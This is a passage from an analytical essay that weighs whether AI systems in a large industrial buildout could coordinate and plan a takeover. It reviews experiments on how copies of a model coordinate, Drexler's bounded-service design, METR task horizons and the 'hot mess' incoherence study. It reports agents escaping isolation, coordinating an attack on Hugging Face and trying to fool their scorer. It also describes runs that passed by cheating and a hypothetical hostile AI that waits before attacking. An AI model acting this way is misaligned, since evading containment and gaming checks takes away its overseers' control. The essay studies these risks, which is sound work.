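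Copies did worse than people when they had to choose differently. They gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people and about 4% for two players picking letters at random. A coordinated attack would need some systems to do different things, and models that think alike may all choose the same job. This matters less if their ordinary work has already given them different roles, as it would in a robot economy.

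*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) covers more than 20 models and reaches a similar conclusion about matching. The models often did as well as people or better at finding a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on subtle cultural knowledge.

In the study by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, though still more often than people did. Hayler and colleagues tested agents in simple games with partners they had not met before, and the best agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. A company's 300,000 copies might therefore agree fairly easily, while the three models behind the robot factory would find it harder.

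### Working together through shared records

In a real buildout, AI systems would often have access to the same files. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use such files to help one another without knowing that other agents were there. Each trial had four agents running on the same model. Each agent received a short arithmetic problem and a place to save notes. The instructions described this place as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

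Two of the four agents needed each other's results. In one trial, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the second those of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither knew the other's number, so they could succeed only if each saved its own sum and read the other's. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone.

The table gives the results from the original laboratory. A trial counts as "read another agent's note" if any of the four agents did so.

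| Model | Read another agent's note | Both paired agents correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

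The differences do not follow the models' general ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 is cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5 but did far better. The differences arose mainly because some models rarely saved their results. Agents almost always read a note once it was visible.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When the researchers removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the original prompt, the number of trials in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got the same result. When that researcher rewrote the tasks and instructions, GPT-6 Astra agents did so in 41 of 50 trials and GPT-5.4 agents in only 2 of 33.

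Abrahamsson and colleagues call this behaviour coordination, but they do not claim that the agents meant to communicate. The notes were unsigned, so an agent might have mistaken another's result for its own. The experiment therefore supports the earlier point that shared records can replace a common planner during construction. It is much weaker evidence that agents would form a common plan against people, because each agent was only trying to answer its own question.

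The same paper reports a study by Tessera and colleagues, who tested 13 models on long tasks in simulated worlds where agents could talk to one another. Models that did well individually did not necessarily coordinate well. This fits the scenario's description of Agent-2.

### Agents that found one another

An incident in July 2026 went much further than these experiments. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn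 how to fool the automated scorer they believed would judge their work.

These agents soon developed something like an organisation, although nobody had joined their contexts. About ten hours after setting up the main message board, one agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newcomer gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, much as the copies in *AI 2027* put the collective first.

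Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes completely separate agents whose projects outlasted individual members. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several that had started from one. She considers the incident more than halfway from the single-agent cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

The incident seriously weakens the argument that separate instances will stay separate because developers have no need to connect them. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents apart, but they connected with each other anyway. The incident also shows that instances of different models can cooperate. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident is little evidence of whether rival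 companies' models would cooperate.

There are other reasons for caution. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration, which might explain their readiness to help. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and they warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents worked together. The agents duplicated one another's work, and some of their disagreements over shared equipment turned into conflicts.

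They also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Most were trying to fool the same scorer at the same time, so a discovery by one could help hundreds of others. A turbine scheduler and a lorry router would have no common task like this unless they already shared a hostile aim. The agents' organisation was fragile. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

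## Bounded tasks and short planning horizons

Each agent in the attack on Hugging Face had a test to finish, after which its run would end. The agents still organised themselves for a few days. A robot economy would take years to build, however, and the sceptic doubts that anyone needs an AI that plans so far ahead. If people can complete a long project by handing out short jobs, they can build the factories without creating a system that has a reason to wait for a chance to turn against them.

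### Drexler's division of labour

The engineer Eric Drexler has defended this approach since 2019, when he published a report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating documents, designing circuits and developing further services. Together they could do everything people want from a general-purpose agent, without needing a single agent to run them all.

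In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler explains how people could organise AI systems for a large project. He divides the work into four roles:

- Planning systems draft several alternative plans. A draft is only information and commits nobody to anything.
- People choose a plan or ask for changes, with the help of systems that analyse the drafts.
- Action systems carry out particular tasks, each with limited authority and resources.
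- Assessment systems observe the results and report on them, so that people can revise the plan.

The limits restrict what a system may do and spend but not its ability. Drexler wants the most capable system available in every role, even if it is superintelligent. The systems have what he calls responsive agency, meaning they act when someone gives them a task or role. He thinks training produces this by default, since developers select for useful work.

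A long project also requires retaining the knowledge gained along the way. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of machines that pool their experience, so that each benefits from what the others have encountered. The knowledge lasts for years, although no machine needs a goal that lasts that long.

### A power station built in stages

Suppose a utility wants a new power station to supply several chip plants, and expects the work to take seven years. Its board asks three planning systems for proposals. Each spends a day on a draft that covers the site, the turbines, the cost and the schedule, and then its run ends. A system from another developer checks the drafts for flood risk and unrealistic prices. The board picks one draft but pays only for the first stage, a nine-month ground survey.

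During the survey, one AI system books drilling crews and can spend up to £2 million. Another designs the foundations and can't spend anything. Both lose their access to the company's accounts when the stage ends. An assessment system compares the drilling results with the plan and reports that the soil is softer than expected. The board can then pay for deeper foundations, move the site or cancel. If it goes ahead, new instances read the drawings and records and start the next stage.

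| Step | What AI systems do | When their job ends | Who holds the long-term aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to build | Nothing | – | The board, which wants decades of cheap power |
| Drafting | Write alternative plans | On delivery of the draft | The board |
| Choosing | Compare the drafts | When the board votes | The board |
| Building | Survey, design, order and schedule | When the stage or its budget ends | The board and its project managers |
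| Assessing | Compare results with the plan | On delivery of the report | The board and its lenders, who decide whether to fund the next stage |
| Operating | Control turbines and plan repairs | At the end of each shift or repair | The station's managers |

The planning systems have to reason about all seven years. For instance, they must order the turbines early enough for them to arrive in year four. But none of the systems needs to have the turbines' arrival as a goal, because its job is to write a good draft. An AI can therefore think far ahead for someone else without having a long goal horizon of its own.

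If the board accepts whatever the planning systems recommend, those systems control the project, even though each one stops running when its draft is finished. Suppose one model drafts the plans for fifty power stations, with a separate instance for each, and its weights contain a hostile aim. Every instance could recommend control systems that run without staff and truthfully explain that they save money. All fifty boards might agree, and no instance would need to know about the others. Having another developer's model check the drafts would help, provided that model didn't have the same aim.

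Boards are also slow. A board that met monthly and settled twenty questions each time would make 1,680 decisions in seven years. The AI systems on a busy site might face that many in a day, so somebody has to decide which questions reach the board. A utility in a hurry could give that job to a permanent AI project manager, which would then be the long-range planner that Drexler's design leaves out.

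### Possible designs and actual ones

Drexler argues that he has the easier case to prove. He says that people who fear AI as a kind of creature must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent, whereas he needs to show only that some designs keep capable systems bounded and steerable.

He is probably right that such designs exist. People already build power stations through committees, contracts and staged budgets, and no AI in the example above needs to want the station finished. The comparison with human projects is imperfect, though. Human engineers often fix problems that fall between two contracts because they care about the result, while a system that cares only about its own task might leave those problems alone. Assessment systems would have to find them, which would make the project slower and more expensive but not impossible.

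But defenders of the buildout story don't need the universal claim. *AI 2027* requires only that one leading company build one hostile long-range agent and give it enough power, and a thousand well-designed power stations would not prevent that. Safety therefore depends on what developers and their customers build, and Drexler largely accepts this. He writes that safety requires deliberate design, that his architecture leaves some ways of failing unaddressed, and that AI systems can learn goal-directed behaviour from the human writing they train on.

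The limits must also hold when a system has a reason to break them, and OpenAI's failed in the Hugging Face attack. A utility that relied on Drexler's design would need spending limits and access controls that a very capable system could not bypass. The design becomes harder to enforce as the systems in each role become more capable.

### Why long-range planning might not pay

Drexler's argument does not settle whether a long-range AI would do the job better. If it did, builders might want one even though they could manage without it. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that its advantage would be small.

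The two computer scientists call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Examples are winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification. A long-term goal requires planning on the scale of a takeover, which spans long periods and involves many people. A company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, since nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it.

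Barak and Edelman say that humans would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and, in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals were powerful. They concentrate on the second condition. A hostile planner would have to outperform people working with excellent short-term AI of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every post. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage.

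One of their reasons is that the future becomes unpredictable. Weather models easily beat simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage disappears as the forecast gets longer. Small errors in a chaotic system grow roughly exponentially, so extra ability helps little. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster's error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Making the first measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add the same again.

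Barak and Edelman argue that companies and countries resemble chaotic systems in their sensitivity to small changes, without claiming that they meet the formal definition. They conclude that AI will be most useful over medium time horizons, where prediction is difficult but possible. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could check the reasoning and the results. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, much as a chess program may give up its queen because of a huge number of possible later moves. The company's owners would have to trust the AI for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do so.

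Their other evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, near the 80th percentile. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, near the 88th percentile, but earned a third as much as the chief executives. If fast information processing were the key to leading large organisations, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

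They also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a model would finish about 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. If it gets a reward only for finishing, it would rarely get any useful feedback on the longer tasks. Games such as chess avoid part of this problem because a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which isn't possible with a half-built power station.

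### Replies about chaos, goals and executives

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the discussion under the essay that AI's comparative advantage would probably be greatest in short, well-defined decisions. He also thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay the most dangerous problems, though not indefinitely. But he rejected the claim that long-term AI would not come to dominate, partly because he saw two ways training on short tasks could produce long-term goals.

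Another critic in the discussion objected to the comparison with weather. Weather stays within a familiar range, so a forecaster who knows nothing about next January can still use the average for past Januaries. Wealth and technology have not settled into one. A country that invests heavily may be richer decades later, even though nobody can predict its quarterly growth. Barak answered that simple rules capture such trends about as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise. The critic replied that faster processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from a goal for the coming decades and work back to this year's steps.

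Barak's answer weakens the buildout story less than it weakens stories about elaborate schemes. For most of the buildout, the AI in *AI 2027* follows a simple rule: be helpful, gain power, and wait until attacking is safe. It can adjust the details every week. If simple rules do as well as brilliant forecasts over long periods, a hostile AI can use them too. Unpredictability makes it harder for the AI to know whether people will retrain or replace it while it waits, but the earlier calculation showed that this risk may be worth taking.

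The same critic argued that people would struggle to direct short-term AI because even short-term goals can be hard to specify. For example, in a conflict between hackers, someone has to define what counts as a successful defence. Barak replied that security experts already catalogue flaws and can test whether an attack works. The critic accepted that hacking was a poor example, but said that a formal proof of security can miss a hardware fault and that biological defences would be even harder to verify. At a power station, engineers can test whether a foundation bears its load, but no simple test can confirm that nobody has hidden a way to take over the controls.

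The evidence on executives is weak. Christiano called it the weakest part of the essay, because experience matters a great deal for executives, companies don't always choose the best candidate, and a single test score doesn't measure many kinds of ability. In the Swedish figures, average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. Another commenter cited a study of the same data that modestly linked higher ability to larger companies and higher pay. Other research found that individual executives consistently affect their companies' performance. Differences among people are still a poor guide to what a system far outside the human range could do.

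Christiano also questioned whether people using short-term AI could contain an AI that plans over the long term. People would depend on AI systems to detect and stop other AI systems, and if many of these systems were misaligned, the defenders might join the attack. Humans with AI assistants therefore have the advantage over a hostile planner only if they can trust those assistants, and giving the assistants short tasks does not guarantee that.

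Long-range AI might become popular even if its advantage is small. One reader suggested that long-range planning might help only as much as a 50% increase in computing power, and that almost everyone would still use it. So even if Barak and Edelman are right that planning has diminishing returns, they could be wrong about what companies will buy.

### How people use agents now

Surveys and usage records show that AI agents mostly do short jobs with frequent human involvement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. Of the 60 systems with data on this, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent for medical insurance always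 looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the overall goal.

This is close to Drexler's design, but the builders had a different motive: they limited their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, including reliability, and only 3% chose governance. If agents become reliable, that reason for limiting them will weaken. Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement could still last as a deliberate choice. Their sample came partly from their own professional contacts, and it is now more than a year old.

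Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. The median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. When customers used Anthropic's models in their own software, about 73% of the actions that agents took through software tools appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did.

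People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had already run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, which is still a form of control. But Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, and a buildout would consist largely of complex work.

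The company concluded that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. Agents could therefore start working alone for longer without a new model, if users asked to approve fewer actions and delegated more. But nearly half of the tool use was for software engineering, and no other industry accounted for more than a few per cent, so we can infer little from these figures about how a utility or a gear factory would use agents.

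Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on the company's own research. According to a Russian-language summary by the technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. About 88% of code changes still need work from a person, and people review every change before release. People also remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong, which are the choices Drexler would leave to them.

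### The direction of change

Most measures have moved towards longer and more independent work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help, and sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns (Anthropic) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
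| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff (Anthropic) | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |
| Code changes delegated entirely to agents at Google DeepMind (iXBT) | 7.5%, April 2026 | 11.9%, September 2026 |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks completed alone (OpenAI) | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Four-to-eight-hour research tasks completed alone (OpenAI) | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

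The longest Claude Code turns became slightly shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had arrived. The other measures have only two data points each, too few for a confident forecast. Google DeepMind's fully delegated share would pass half in about three and a half years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about sixteen months if it kept growing by the same proportion each month.

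OpenAI's figures also weaken Barak and Edelman's point about training. Agents have improved quickly on work that would take a person most of a day, despite whatever difficulty long tasks cause. The improvement is uneven, since the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. All these tasks are still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition and far shorter than a seven-year project.

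Some companies already attempt larger projects by giving agents a detailed specification. In 2026, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not defined what it counted as human intervention. Google also released neither the code nor the records of the run, so outsiders can't tell how much the agents achieved. If Google's account is roughly right, people wrote down the long-term aim before the work began, and the agents pursued it without further guidance. That would support Drexler on what is possible, but it would also mean that people gave up most of their chances to change course.

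The current level of human control therefore supports the sceptic much better than the trend does. A longer task can still be bounded, so an agent that works alone for a week fits Drexler's design if a person decides what it does the week after. It would matter more if AI systems took over that decision, and Google DeepMind has begun to move in this direction. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (November 2026) reports that agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for developing Gemini, the company's main AI model. They use it to run experiments on their own, and Google DeepMind intends to increase their share.

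## How well AI systems keep to a goal over long runs

An agent that runs its own experiments for a week has to remember what it is trying to find out. A hostile planner in the buildout story would have to keep one aim for years while doing mostly unrelated work. Researchers have mainly measured whether agents can finish long tasks, and only a few experiments test whether an agent's goal changes along the way.

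### METR's task horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times per task, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

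The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. The people in these tests start each task without background on the project, as a new freelancer would, so someone who already worked on it might need much less time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can finish, based on the time a person would need, on 20 November. According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about three and a half hours.

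The growth in time horizons is real, but the exact figures are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had been timed on people; METR staff estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a curve-fitting mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could no longer determine the model's limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate for this model as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

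Some runs also succeeded by cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed automatic scoring. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates too.

It also added tasks that call for judgement, and agents do worse on these. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough, though they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. A robot economy would involve many decisions that call for judgement, such as which mine to open or which chip design to invest in, and a high score on coding tasks is weak evidence that an agent could make them well.

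### From one week to five years

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a ruinous mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Statisticians call such a risk a constant hazard. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

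P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, would do as follows:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 hours (one day) | 87% |
| 40 hours (one week) | 50% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 6% |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | About one in a quadrillion |

Five years of work comes to about 10,000 hours. To have an even chance of completing such a project, an agent would need a horizon 250 times longer than 40 hours, which takes about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256). How soon that might happen depends on which of METR's doubling times one extrapolates.

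| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards (January 2026 estimate) | 196 days | 4.3 years |
| 2023 onwards (January 2026 estimate) | 131 days | 2.9 years |
| 2024 onwards (January 2026 estimate) | 89 days | 1.9 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.4 years |

Eight doublings is slightly less growth than METR has recorded since March 2023, when GPT-4 could handle tasks of about four minutes, so the extrapolation is long but not absurd. But a 50% chance of success is low for a five-year project. Under the constant-hazard model, a 90% chance requires a horizon of about 66,000 hours, nearly eleven doublings from today. A 99% chance requires 690,000 hours, or fourteen doublings, which would take a little over four years at the November rate.

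### Where the constant-hazard model breaks down

The formula treats every ruinous mistake as final. A competent engineer makes many mistakes over a five-year project but still finishes it, because she checks her work and fixes them. Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon learned to catch and fix 90% of the mistakes that now ruin its work. Its hazard would fall to a tenth, and its horizon would rise to 400 hours. If it caught 99.6%, its horizon would reach 10,000 hours. A modest improvement in self-checking could therefore lengthen the horizon by several doublings. But some mistakes can't be repaired, and others stay hidden until a great deal depends on them, such as a weak foundation discovered after the turbine hall above it is finished.

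METR's results for GPT-5 show another problem with assuming a constant hazard. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, so a constant hazard would give it between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on each task. With six attempts at each, only 3% to 7% of the tasks should have come out the same way every time, but about two-thirds did.

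An agent, then, often fails because the task includes something it cannot do, and less often by chance. The formula may still describe the average over many tasks, but an agent might continue routine work for far longer than the formula predicts and then fail immediately at a step that needs a skill it lacks.

Results from real work are similar. In OpenAI's October figures, success fell only from 46% to 35% when research tasks doubled in length. If doubling the length squared the chance of success, it would have fallen to 21%. The March figures show the same pattern. Self-repair could explain this, but it could also be that researchers hand over long jobs only when those jobs are fairly routine.

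The author and investor Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same companies' data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI has been widening since June, and that *AI 2027* overstated real-world horizons more than a hundredfold.

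Naam is right that the benchmark overstates the agents' abilities, but his figures are a poor basis for predicting long runs. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, an 80% chance of completing a 16-minute task would imply a 50% chance at about 50 minutes and less than a 1% chance at six hours. OpenAI's agents complete about a third of six-hour tasks. Agents in real workplaces evidently fail at many short jobs for reasons other than length and manage many long ones. The short failures would worry a company that wanted a dependable planner, but long successes are already common, which matters to anyone worried about a hostile one.

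METR's idea of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault and choosing the next step requires knowing what has already failed. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The power station built in stages would involve some work like the debugging, but most of the work could be split into separate pieces, so its builders would not need agents with five-year horizons.

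Waiting five years to attack is also not a five-year task in METR's sense, because a hostile AI can make ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong turbine, and still have its aim. Only a narrower set of mistakes would end its plan, such as revealing the aim or ceasing to have it, and METR's tasks do not measure how often those happen.

### The hot mess

Most stories about hostile AI assume that a failing system will fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether that is how models actually fail. The alternative is that a model fails as a "hot mess", taking actions that don't serve any goal. To tell these apart, they used a standard result from statistics:

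error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results of repeated attempts at the same task spread around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

Imagine three control systems that should each hold a power station's output at 100 megawatts. Each makes two attempts:

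| Output in the two attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 and 104 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 96 and 104 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 101 and 105 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The system that always produces 104 instead of 100 behaves as though it had a different target, while the one that produces 96 and then 104 seems to have the right target but hit it imprecisely. An operator would see the same total error in both, but they need different fixes.

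Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions designed to reveal risky attitudes, such as a model's attitude to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average gap between that prediction and the individual attempts. For software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

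#### Longer reasoning

Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. They grouped the questions by average length of reasoning and found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. This held for all the models and kinds of task.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the difficulty may be to blame. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length, and the longer half had much higher error-incoherence even though the two halves were about equally accurate. The question's difficulty can't explain that difference.

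This still doesn't show that long reasoning *causes* inconsistency. A model that has taken a wrong turn may keep going because it is confused, in which case the unplanned extra length is a symptom. Another result supports this reading and suggests that planned thinking helps a little. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that tells a model to think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

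#### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion weights, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors, both consistent and inconsistent, at every level of difficulty.

In a second experiment, Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, then trained small models of various sizes from scratch to imitate it. Bigger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. If large language models develop in the same way, they will learn a goal before they can reliably reach it. But this was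 a toy problem with one goal, which the researchers supplied.

The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models by intelligence, and a second group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. The survey measured only impressions, though, and a clever person's behaviour may look incoherent to an observer who cannot follow the reasons for it.

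In their summary of the research, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and how incoherent a system's errors are "inconsistent". The data support the conclusion that model size alone doesn't make errors consistent, but not the stronger claim that smarter systems will make more incoherent errors.

#### Problems with a ratio

Error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier. If a model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and its successor has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Yet the successor's attempts vary far less, and its total error is a hundredth of the first model's. A nearly perfect system whose rare mistakes are all different would score close to 1, so a high score does not by itself mean that a system is erratic.

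Bias and variance are defined only relative to a correct answer. In the buildout story, a hostile AI that behaves well for five years gives the correct answer throughout, so it has no error to divide into bias and variance. Its bias would appear on the day it attacked. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clear targets and that this limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

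They nonetheless take the results as evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They give two reasons. First, a language model produces one step after another and has no built-in tendency to steer towards a goal, so developers must train that into it. Second, small variations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them.

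Both reasons depend on what developers do next. Developers are trying hard to train models that steer towards goals and correct their own errors, because customers want long jobs done. Hägele and colleagues still worry about a different kind of consistent failure, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the model learns exactly that. They think this could come to account for most of the remaining error as models improve.

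### Separate copies and single runs

The experiments compared many attempts by the same model, each starting afresh, so they measured whether copies of a model make the same errors. They did not measure whether a model keeps a steady aim within a single run.

Error-incoherence does not distinguish a group of steady planners with different goals from a group of muddled ones. If ten copies of a system each adopted a different goal at the start and pursued it to the end, their results would scatter widely and their error-incoherence would be high, even though every run was coherent. Error-incoherence can also be zero when every copy abandons its assigned goal, if they all do so at the same point and take up the same new one.

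The findings count most against the version of the story in which copies act together because they share weights. In one open-ended test, Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time Hägele and colleagues asked it about being disconnected. If copies give different answers to that question, they may also differ about whether to attack people. However, Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and its answers had no consequences for it.

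More recent models still perform inconsistently from one attempt to the next. ShellBench, which tests agents on personal chores such as paying bills and arranging calendars, repeats each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. An agent with an independent 79% chance of success on each run of every task would produce about that result. Such an agent is useful to a person who can check its work and run it again, but it would be unreliable in a conspiracy that had to succeed at the first attempt.

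Combining several attempts can reduce scattered errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias did not change. So a group of copies that pooled their judgements could be much more consistent than any one of them. Hägele and colleagues also point out that averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world. An attack, for example, can't be made 32 times and averaged. But copies that could send each other messages could pool their judgements on whether to attack before any of them acted.

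### Running a simulated business

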